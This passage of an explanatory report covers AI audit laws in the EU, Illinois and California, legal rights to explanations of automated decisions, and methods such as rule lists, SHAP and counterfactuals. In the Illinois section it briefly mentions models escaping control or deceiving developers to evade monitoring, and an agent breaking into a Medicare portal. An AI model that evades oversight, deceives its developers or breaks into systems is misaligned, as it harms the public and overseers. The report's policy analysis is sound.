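Large accounting and consulting firms did much of the first round of audits. EY audited Meta, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. The reports, which the platforms published in late 2024, contained negative conclusions on particular duties alongside many positive ones, so auditors were willing to criticise paying clients. But they declined to reach a conclusion on some duties that the Commission was already investigating, so readers learned least about the conduct that had raised the most suspicion. The auditors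 had reason to be cautious about anticipating a regulator's decision.

A platform that receives anything less than a positive opinion has one month to set out how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations or justify not doing so. Only regulators can punish a breach, with fines of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission imposed its first fine under the Act, €120 million, on X in December 2025. It had opened its investigation of X two years earlier, before the first audits, so the case does not show that audits lead to penalties.

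### Illinois and the developers of frontier models

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of frontier AI developers. California and New York already had frontier AI laws, but advocates had failed to get an audit requirement into either (MultiState, *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). Illinois acted despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws regulating AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

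The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires audits of "large frontier developers". These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

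The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An incident counts only if the model gave expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. Each large developer must publish and follow a framework describing how it will assess and reduce these risks. The framework must also cover models the company uses only internally.

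The auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The text limits the audit to "this Section", which contains the duties on frameworks, public reports and truthful statements, although several law firms summarise it as an audit of compliance with the whole Act. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in another section, so the auditor need not check whether the developer has met it.

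The incident rules would probably not have covered the Australian case of June 2026, in which an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare data portal. A "critical safety incident" generally involves death, injury or the harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nothing in the public accounts of the breach meets these conditions. The audit might have been more useful, because an auditor would have had to examine how OpenAI managed the risks of internal models, including models that circumvent oversight.

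Companies largely set the standards they are audited against. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to adding safeguards before releasing any model that scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. If its new model scores 65% and it releases the model without the safeguards, the auditor should report a deviation. But the developer can first raise the limit to 70%, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. The auditor may then find that the company has complied, although the model is just as dangerous. The law also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but few of these exist yet for frontier AI.

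The developer must give the auditor all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may forbid notes or copies. The law doesn't mention testing the models, so a developer could argue that documents are enough, but an auditor could answer that nobody can judge whether a safeguard works without testing it.

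The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, as the polluting plants in Gujarat did under the old system. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment must not depend on the findings. Qualified auditors will be scarce at first. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), financial auditors are likely to lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers are likely to lack audit experience or the independence the law demands.

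Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer has to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send that copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer can remove trade secrets and details that might endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but has to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow. Even if the two offices ask for the report, the Act entitles them only to a copy with redactions, so they may be unable to read the most important findings in an audit of safeguards against biological weapons.

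The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one if a developer skips the audit, makes misleading statements or breaks its own framework. Individuals cannot sue under the Act. The penalties are small for companies of this size. A first penalty would be less than 0.2% of any covered developer's yearly revenue, and it could be less than the cost of an audit with access to internal records and part of the model, which Brundage and colleagues put at $1 million or more. The larger risk may be what the audit reveals. Cooley warns that reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in the audit.

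### California's rules for auditors

California approached the problem from the other side. In September 2026 it passed two laws that regulate auditors without requiring anyone to hire one.

The first, SB 813, went through several very different versions. CalMatters' legislative record, *SB 813* (2026), shows that an early draft would have let private organisations certify AI models. Developers could have used the certificate as a defence if someone sued over injuries a certified model caused. A later draft weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which an injured person could try to rebut. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) shows that by July 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would have written minimum and advanced standards for AI systems.

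None of that became law. The final text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires California's Government Operations Agency to set up a way to designate "independent verification organisations" by January 2028. An applicant must show its qualifications and propose its measurements and methods. The agency will look at the applicant's technical staff, conflicts of interest and independence, and must have procedures for suspending an organisation. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is relevant but not conclusive.

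Dropping the legal protection removed developers' main reason to volunteer for an audit. It also removed the risk that a developer would buy that protection from a lenient certifier, to the detriment of people its product injured. A company may still want an audit to reassure customers or to show a jury that it took care, but these incentives are weaker.

The second law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. From January 2029, according to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), only registered auditors may sell or conduct AI audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. To register, an auditor must, among other things, describe its services and standard procedure and give the basis for any claims about how accurate or reliable its methods are, but it doesn't have to pass an examination.

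The rules on conduct are more demanding. Auditors may not examine their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who held a relevant position at the client in the previous year. Reports must describe the limits of the audit, including gaps in evidence and access, and auditors must keep their supporting documents for ten years. Anyone can report misconduct to the state, which may investigate and remove an auditor from the register. Licensed accountants can meet several of these duties by following their profession's rules. The report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it.

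Virginia has only begun to consider licensing auditors. HB 797 directs a legislative commission to recommend how the state should do so, which could lead to a bill in early 2027, according to *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*. The article is by the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised lawmakers on the Illinois and California bills.

| | Criteria | Auditor's access | What becomes public | Consequences |
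|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York City, Local Law 144 | A formula for impact ratios, without a pass mark | Not specified | A summary on the employer's website | Fines of up to $1,500 per violation per day, but none for a bad ratio |
| EU, Digital Services Act | The platform's legal duties, some of them very general | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The report, without confidential parts | A written response to the findings, and fines of up to 6% of turnover for breaches |
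| Illinois, SB 315 | Duties on frameworks and reporting, including the developer's own framework | Materials "reasonably necessary", under the developer's security rules | A summary and a redacted report | Penalties of up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California, SB 813 and AB 1405 | Widely recognised standards where they exist | No right of access, but the report must disclose gaps | Details of the auditor, but not the audit report | An auditor can lose its designation or registration |

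### Whether Illinois avoids New York's failures

Illinois has largely solved the problem of determining which companies its law covers. The law relies on computing power and revenue, which are easier to establish than how much weight a manager gives a score, and a company cannot escape it by saying that a person makes the final decision. From January 2027, large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will publish a list of those that file. Anyone can then check whether a company on the list has posted an audit in its first year. A developer might understate the computing power it used, but the largest companies could hardly hide that they train frontier models.

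Enforcement should also be easier in Illinois, which has to watch a small number of large companies that pay for the law's administration, while New York's department has to watch a whole city's employers. Illinois receives every redacted report directly, so it doesn't need researchers to spend hundreds of hours searching websites. Employees who work on safety incidents can report violations with legal protection, and they are likely to know much more than a rejected job applicant does. Still, the attorney general's office will need technical staff to recognise a superficial audit. New York's department overlooked at least 16 potential problems in audits that consist mostly of simple division, and a report on a developer's safeguards will be much harder to judge.

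Neither New York's law nor Illinois's sets a pass mark, but New York employers must publish a number that outsiders can compare with 0.8. In Illinois, two frontier developers can write different frameworks and both receive favourable audits, so a reader would have to compare the frameworks to find out which company accepts more risk. Requiring every developer to meet the same limit would solve this, but lawmakers would have had to choose the limit in 2026 for models that don't exist yet.

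Illinois requires audits but has no register of auditors. California will have a register, though it requires no audits itself, and a developer can use a California-registered auditor for its Illinois audit. However, the first Illinois audits are due a year before California's registration requirement begins. Illinois will also accept compliance with a federal law instead of its own if the federal law includes equivalent audits, but Congress has not passed such a law.

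## Legal duties to explain a decision

Someone rejected by an automated tool can't learn from an audit report what happened in her own case. In the European Union, she can seek an explanation mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 bars companies from making fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Article 15 lets her request her data and, where the decision was fully automated, "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this phrase entitles anyone to an explanation of a particular decision, until the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, settled the question in February 2025 in a case about a phone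 contract.

### The refused phone contract

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (CJEU, 2025) concerned a woman identified as CK. An Austrian mobile operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month, relying on an automated credit assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its method was a trade secret. In October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the GDPR. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" in calculating her score, which did not let her understand the result.

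That ruling was final, but CK still got no explanation. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the agency had done enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. CK challenged the city's decision before the Vienna Administrative Court, which had to work out what the agency should hand over. The court appointed an expert, who listed the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

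The expert also wanted CK to be able to check the answer, so the agency would have to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. If the disclosed formula did not reproduce those scores, it could not be the one the agency used.

The Vienna court had good reason to want such a check. The information the agency had given CK, including a score, showed that her credit standing was very good, yet in the actual assessment she had been treated as unable to pay €10 a month. The agency may have disclosed one score to her and sent the operator another, but the judgment does not settle this.

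In 2022 the Vienna court referred six questions to the CJEU. It asked how detailed the information had to be and whether it had to enable CK to contest the refusal. It also asked whether she must be able to verify the information, since the right to it would be useless if companies could safely falsify it. The remaining questions concerned trade secrets and other people's data.

### What counts as an explanation

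The CJEU found that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", covering both how the automated process works and the result it produced. The company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. She must be able to understand which of her data the company used and how, although the judgment does not define each word of that phrase. "Actually applied" rules out a general brochure about credit scoring or a description of a method other than the one that produced the refusal.

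A company can't meet this duty by handing over a complex formula or by listing every step of the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. An invented scoring rule shows the difficulty. Suppose an agency estimates the probability p that a customer will pay her bills as

p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z = 1.5 − 0.9m + 0.1y

Here m is the number of times she has moved house in the past three years, and y is the number of years she has been with her bank. The phone company accepts anyone with a p of at least 0.70. A customer who has moved twice and been with her bank for five years gets z = 0.2 and p ≈ 0.55, so the company refuses her. The formula is complete and accurate, but most customers could not use it to work out what had counted against them, and a real model may have hundreds of inputs.

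Suppose the agency instead tells her that the company would have accepted her if she had moved only once (p ≈ 0.75). If she did move only once, and the agency recorded the move twice, she now knows what to contest. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation. The CJEU suggested that a national court could accept information of this kind, about how far different data would have changed the result. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (recent-ecl, 2025), a consumer law commentary, treats it as mandatory for companies, but the court offered it only as one way to satisfy the duty.

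The method gives the company considerable choice in how it explains a decision. The woman would also have passed with 12 years at her bank instead of five, and the agency could mention either fact. A company that does not want to discuss one factor can truthfully explain the refusal by citing another.

In a March 2025 circular, the Austrian data protection authority warned the financial trade association that a general description of scoring will probably not be enough, and that an explanation must address the individual's own case (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025). Companies that fail to comply risk a fine, even if they did not know they were breaking the law.

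The CJEU also held that if the agency had withheld the profile it made for the operator, CK could demand it as part of her data, and the agency would have to explain why that result differed from the one it had shown her. But the court did not adopt the expert's list of comparison scores or expressly grant a right to verify an explanation. CK can check that the agency has her correct address, but not whether it affected her score.

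### Trade secrets go to a court or authority

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would endanger a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that member states may not decide such cases in advance. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs both sides' interests and decides how much the person may see. The Austrian provision remained in the statute after the ruling, but authorities and courts may no longer apply it, according to the data protection blog datenschutz notizen.

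This is a sensible compromise, because neither party can decide the dispute alone, but it will be difficult to carry out. The law firm Stibbe, in *CJEU confirms "right of explanation"*, raises three problems. Most data protection authorities have no legal power to decide what counts as a trade secret. It is unclear whether the company has to submit its whole method or only the parts relevant to the request. And authorities spend far less on computer security than the companies whose secrets they would hold, which could attract thieves. Stibbe suggests secure data rooms like those companies use in mergers, and advises clients to find explanations that don't reveal the secret at all. The counterfactual above is such an explanation, since nobody could reconstruct the formula from a single statement of that kind.

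### When a score counts as a decision

Credit agencies also used to argue that they only calculate scores and leave the decision to the lender. The CJEU rejected this defence in December 2023 in *OQ v Land Hessen*, usually known as the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused a loan to a woman with a poor SCHUFA score. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

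The CJEU held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, because otherwise the woman would have had no way to learn how her score was calculated. The lender did not know, and SCHUFA would have owed her no explanation. Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out that the ruling relied on the German court's factual finding that an insufficient score led to refusal "in almost all cases". The German court still had to decide whether national law permitted such scoring, as the law firm Michalsons notes.

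It remains uncertain how strong the reliance has to be. If a bank refuses 98 of every 100 applicants who score below its limit, the score clearly decides the matter, even if an employee signs each letter. If loan officers read the files and approve 40 of the 100, the agency has a much better argument that it only gave advice. Yet the agency may not know how heavily a bank relies on its scores. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, doubts that it would be commercially viable for agencies to audit their customers' decisions or have their own staff review scores. The firm notes that the courts in CK's case simply treated the score as a decision.

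This question matters less for loans under a newer law, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026. It gives consumers a right to an explanation from the lender whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing of their data, even if an employee also takes part.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of a package on data law, separate from the Omnibus that amended the AI Act. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the Commission wants to move away from the general ban on fully automated decisions. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The Commission also wanted to let companies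 refuse access requests made for purposes other than data protection. That could affect anyone who asks for an explanation in order to sue, because the right to an explanation in CK's case is part of the right of access.

The first compromise text that member states discussed left out the rewrite of Article 22, according to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that the governments agreed a common position on 21 October 2026, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament should settle its own position in February 2027 and will then negotiate with the governments. Until those negotiations finish, Articles 15 and 22 apply as the CJEU has interpreted them.

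### Article 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act adds a second right to an explanation. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a listed high-risk system, such as a hiring or credit-scoring tool, but not a system that manages critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can then ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

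Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the right to an explanation in Article 86 of the EU AI Act also applies when a person makes the final decision. If a recruiter reads a tool's ranking, considers the applications and rejects someone near the bottom, the GDPR may not entitle that applicant to an explanation, but Article 86 would. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so the two laws will often have to be read together.

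Which company a person can ask for an explanation can also depend on the law they rely on. Under the SCHUFA judgment, someone in CK's position can question the agency that calculated the score. Under Article 86, she would normally have to ask the operator that refused her, which may have received only the score.

It is not entirely clear when Article 86 starts to apply, but people probably can't rely on it before 2 December 2027, the date to which the European Parliament and Council postponed the main duties on high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, but it depends on the rules that define which systems are high-risk. The exemption for systems already on the market may weaken the right further, because a private employer using an exempt tool could argue that it owes rejected applicants no explanation under the Act.

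Two Bulgarian cases on the meaning of Article 86 have reached the CJEU. In the first, a telecoms company sued a customer over unpaid bills, and he objected to how it automatically calculated fees, according to Inside Global Tech's *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025) lists 17 questions, including whether a consumer may learn which algorithm produced his invoices and whether a court may demand the source code. Phone billing is not on the Act's high-risk list, so the customer has a weak claim regardless of when Article 86 starts to apply.

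The second case is a dispute between two insurers in which an expert used software to prepare a report for the court. The Bulgarian judge asks whether the expert must account for every calculation or only check the result against professional experience. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI* argues that if experts must disclose the whole algorithm, they can hardly use commercial software in court, but if they need not disclose it, the software's licence will determine how much they can explain. Both cases were still undecided in May 2026, when Smith's *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (2026) concluded that neither could yet succeed under Article 86.

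### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, as amended in 1976, requires American lenders that refuse credit to state their specific reasons or tell applicants that they can ask for them. Regulation B, the federal rule that implements the Act, requires lenders to give the principal reasons. A lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score or did not meet its internal standards.

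The official commentary on Regulation B requires a lender's stated reasons to describe the factors it actually considered. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the lender has to disclose it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against her, so it may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short. An applicant who had moved twice would learn less from this than from the counterfactual the CJEU suggested.

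The commentary also lets lenders choose how to pick the reasons. Accepted methods include comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. In this invented example, the two methods give different reasons for the same person.

| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
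|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 38 |
| Length of residence | 10 | 25 | 24 |
| Credit history | 30 | 35 | 42 |

Her largest shortfall is 15 points for length of residence under the first method and 18 points for income under the second. Both notices would describe real factors in the score, but she might respond to the first by waiting and to the second by looking for a better-paid job.

In circulars of 2022 and 2023, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, argued that a lender can't use the complexity of its AI model to excuse vague reasons. It also argued that ticking the nearest item on a standard form isn't enough if that item doesn't reflect the real reason. In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents on various subjects, so lenders can't assume that any of its guidance is permanent. The duty itself comes from the statute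 and Regulation B, not from the circulars, and the bureau can change the regulation only through formal rule-making.

No general federal law gives rejected job applicants a similar right to reasons. In 2024, Colorado passed a law covering employment, lending, housing and other important decisions. It would have entitled people to the principal reasons for an adverse decision, a chance to correct their data and, where feasible, an appeal to a human reviewer. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower one that takes effect in January 2027. The new law still requires a plain-language account of the decision and of the software's role in it.

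California's privacy agency has written rules that companies must follow from 1 January 2027. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. If a person asks, the company must explain the software's logic and how the company used the output to reach a decision about them. The rules don't apply if an employee understands the output, considers it along with other information, and has the authority to change the decision. As under New York City's audit law, an outsider will find it hard to tell whether that employee exercises judgement. California also lets companies withhold trade secrets but, unlike European law, doesn't require them to show the disputed material to a court or authority.

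### Who needs an explanation

Most of these laws have the affected person in mind, but others need explanations too, and they use them for different purposes.

| Recipient | What the recipient has to decide | What the explanation has to contain |
|---|---|---|
| Affected person | Whether to contest the decision, correct her data or try elsewhere | The few factors that decided her case, and what would have changed the result |
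| Deployer | Whether to follow this output, and whether to keep using the system | Signs that the case is unusual or the output unreliable, and the system's known errors |
| Regulator | Whether the company is breaking the law | The actual method, and records of many decisions |
| Accident investigator | What caused one event, and how to prevent another | The exact inputs, outputs, software version and timing |

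An explanation that helps the customer may be useless to a regulator or the phone company. For the customer, it is clear enough to say that one fewer house move would have changed the result. A regulator would want to know whether counting house moves puts recent immigrants at a disadvantage, and would need thousands of cases to find out. The phone company would want to know whether the score is reliable for people who have just arrived in the country, because if it isn't, the company is turning away good customers.

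Accident investigators need recorded data, as with the aircraft landing aid, and a concise summary is of little use to them. The law can therefore help them more by requiring systems to record this data than by granting a right to an explanation.

### Who checks that the explanation is true

CK's doubts reached the CJEU because she had been refused despite a good score. If the agency had falsely told her that a recent change of address had lowered her score, she would have had no reason to doubt the explanation and no way to test it. The laws forbid false explanations, but people rarely complain about an explanation unless they suspect it is false.

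European data protection authorities can demand all the information they need for an investigation, so they could test an explanation. They also receive confidential material when a company invokes a trade secret. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the authority or court could then independently verify the company's information. The CJEU's answer covers only how to weigh the interests involved, so an authority could decide how much of an explanation to release without checking whether it was true.

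Explanations in American lending come closest to being routinely checked, because federal examiners inspect lenders without waiting for a complaint. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau reported that its examiners had found weaknesses in how some lenders using complex scoring models selected the reasons they gave applicants, and had told those lenders to test and validate their methods. Three months later the bureau announced plans to halve its examinations.

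Checking a simple claim can be quick. An examiner with a working copy of the scoring model could enter the data of the woman who moved twice, change the two moves to one, and see whether the result changes to an acceptance. Neither the GDPR nor the AI Act assigns anyone to run such checks regularly.

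## How explanations of a model's output are produced

A lender that must explain a decision to someone can use a model simple enough to read, assign each fact in the person's file a share of the result, or look for a change in those facts that would have reversed the decision. If the system runs on a language model, the lender can also use the system's written reasoning, logs and internal activity. These methods support different claims about the decision, and checking whether those claims are true requires separate tests.

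### Models simple enough to read

Here is a complete model that predicts whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will be arrested within two years:

- If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
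- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A program called CORELS found these rules in the county's data. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) compares them with COMPAS, a proprietary score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. COMPAS needs more than 130 facts about a person, but the rules are about as accurate on the Florida data.

To explain a prediction, someone reads down the list of rules to the first one that fits. A 22-year-old with two prior offences falls under the second rule, and nothing else about him affected the result. This explanation is stronger than those the other methods produce, because it is the calculation itself. It doesn't show that the rule is fair or that the court has his record right.

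CORELS looks for the list that minimises

share of wrong predictions + λ × number of rules.

If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list would take far too long, but mathematical shortcuts let CORELS find the best list for the Florida data in under a minute.

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that high-stakes decisions should rely on models like this one. A separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, she reasons, because an explanation that always matched the model could replace it. She adds that a judge who reads the three rules can see that they ignore how serious the current charge is, and can allow for that. COMPAS ignores it too, but many judges may not know this. Short models also leave less room for typing errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, a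 form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130).

A readable model helps only people who have access to it. According to Rudin, the documentation of COMPAS suggests that it would be readable if its owner published it. She doubts that the market will supply readable models, because a company can hardly charge for three short rules, and she suggests two possible mandates. The stronger one would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker one would require companies that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable models are on the same task, which an auditor could check by repeating the comparison.

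Theory suggests that simple models should do well at predicting what people will do. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no file contains, such as a future illness. No model can predict these, so many different models are about equally accurate, and some are likely to be simple. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) applies this argument to bail, healthcare and lending, and concludes that opaque models have no advantage there. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that the argument may not apply to problems with little noise. Spotting a pedestrian in a clear photograph is probably one of these.

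*Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2024) compared seven readable models with seven common machine-learning methods on twenty datasets and found no strict trade-off between readability and accuracy, although the usual objection to readable models is that they are sometimes less accurate. The readable models were additive, meaning they learn a separate curve for each input and add up the results. A lender can see from the income curve how much a given income contributed.

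Since then, opaque models have improved. Tabular foundation models are large networks that learn from many tables and can then make predictions about a new one without further training. *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) tested one of them, TabICLv2, on four collections of classification tasks, with at most 1,600 training cases per task. The table gives the average accuracy of TabICLv2 and three older methods. Logistic regression is a simple weighted sum, the explainable boosting machine is an additive model, and CatBoost combines many decision trees.

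| Collection | Logistic regression (readable) | Explainable boosting machine (readable) | CatBoost (opaque) | TabICLv2 (opaque) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-18 | 76.4% | 84.0% | 84.9% | 87.2% |
| TabArena-Lite | 80.6% | 86.5% | 86.6% | 88.0% |
| TALENT | 73.8% | 77.9% | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| BeyondArena | 78.0% | 82.5% | 82.4% | 83.9% |

The boosting machine comes within two percentage points of CatBoost, which supports Rudin. But it trails TabICLv2 by 1.4 to 5.1 points, or 140 to 510 more errors per 10,000 decisions. So her case was stronger against the opaque models of 2018 than it is against those of 2026, at least on tables like these. A lender can't infer the gap on its own data from these averages. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) tested 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found no stable ranking for classification, so a lender would have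 to try several. They also found that methods designed to produce very small models took much longer to train.

Eisenberg and colleagues propose a compromise that fits one weighted sum to the whole dataset, then corrects it for each new case using the 400 past cases that TabICLv2 treats as most similar. The method trails TabICLv2 by only 1.1 points on average. Its weights account exactly for the score it calculates, but they don't show why TabICLv2 picked those 400 cases.

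### Dividing the result among the inputs

A lender that keeps an opaque model can use feature attribution, which gives each fact in an applicant's file a positive or negative share of the result. For example, a model might estimate an applicant's probability of approval from her income and debts. It gives 0.50 with neither fact, 0.70 with only her income, 0.40 with only her debts, and 0.45 with both. How much each fact contributes depends on which one the model receives first.

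| Order | Income | Debts |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.45 − 0.70 = −0.25 |
| Debts first | 0.45 − 0.40 = +0.05 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.125 | −0.175 |

The averages are called Shapley values, after the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who devised them to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Here they add up to −0.05, which is the whole change from 0.50 to 0.45. For a model with a set F of inputs, the share of input i is

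φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, and v(S) is the output when the model knows only the inputs in S. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, it is always ½.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned the Shapley value formula into SHAP, a widely used method that divides a change in a model's output among its inputs. The paper showed that only this division meets three conditions. The shares must add up to the change in the output, and an absent input must get no share. If the model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before to every combination of the other inputs, that input's share must not fall.

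The formula doesn't specify how to calculate the model's output when inputs are missing. Most models can't run with a blank field, so the software fills it with other people's values and averages the outputs. The starting value of 0.50 is therefore the average output for a comparison group chosen by whoever sets up the method. Suppose the lender compares the applicant with approved customers instead of all applicants, and the four figures become 0.80 with neither input, 0.78 with income only, 0.50 with debts only and 0.45 with both. Income now gets −0.035 and debts −0.315, although the model and the applicant's file are unchanged. Her income counted in her favor before because she earns more than the average applicant, but it now counts against her because she earns slightly less than the average approved customer.

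*Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) reports a similar effect in simulated credit records. One applicant had recently fallen badly behind on her payments and was using 53% of her available credit. Compared with a broad sample of people who had narrowly passed, the missed payments were the main reason for her low score. Compared with people who had passed with payment histories more like hers, the main reason was her use of credit. Under Regulation B, a lender could probably defend giving either reason.

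Some software uses a single reference person instead of a group. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) shows that if that person is the average applicant and the model is a simple weighted sum, any input at its average value gets a share of zero. For example, an applicant with average debts would see no contribution from debts, however heavily the model weights them.

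Filling in blanks causes another difficulty. If the software draws each missing value independently, it can create impossible people, such as someone with a €900 balance, a €1,000 credit limit and 20% of the limit in use. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by treating linked fields as one block. The software can instead draw values from people who resemble the applicant in the inputs that aren't missing, but then an input can get a share even if the model doesn't use it. If a model uses income and ignores postcodes, a wealthy postcode still raises the expected income and so the expected output. In a discrimination case, a large share for postcode therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the model used it. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) documents this problem and shows that different versions of the method give very different results, so a lender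 can't rely on the proof that only one division is correct to choose between them.

The calculation can also be slow. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, so software usually estimates the shares from a sample of them. In tests by Eisenberg and colleagues, a general-purpose version of SHAP took about 54 seconds to predict and explain one case. LIME, an older method that makes small changes to a record and fits a weighted sum to the model's outputs, took about 15 seconds. A network trained to imitate SHAP took 0.03 seconds, after a setup of up to two minutes per dataset. A lender explaining a few refusals a day could use any of these methods, but a million explanations at 54 seconds each would take about 620 days on one computer.

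An attribution is also a poor guide to what a person should change. *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning* (2025) gives an example in which raising one input always lowers a person's score, but its attribution is −3 when other people's values range from 2 to 5 and +12 when they range from 2 to 8. Someone who saw the +12 might raise the input and lower their score.

### Finding a change that would reverse the decision

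A counterfactual explanation, such as telling the refused phone customer that she would have passed with one fewer house move, addresses that need more directly. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, treat finding one as an optimisation problem. Starting from the person's record x, the software looks for an altered record x′ that minimises

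λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model, y′ is the result the person wanted, and d measures how far the altered record is from the real one. The first term penalises missing the target and the second penalises large changes. The software raises λ and searches again until the result is close enough to y′.

The distance needs a common scale because a change of one year matters much more than a change of one euro. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, which is how far a typical person is from the median, and then adding up the results. This tends to produce explanations that change only one or two inputs, which people find easier to understand.

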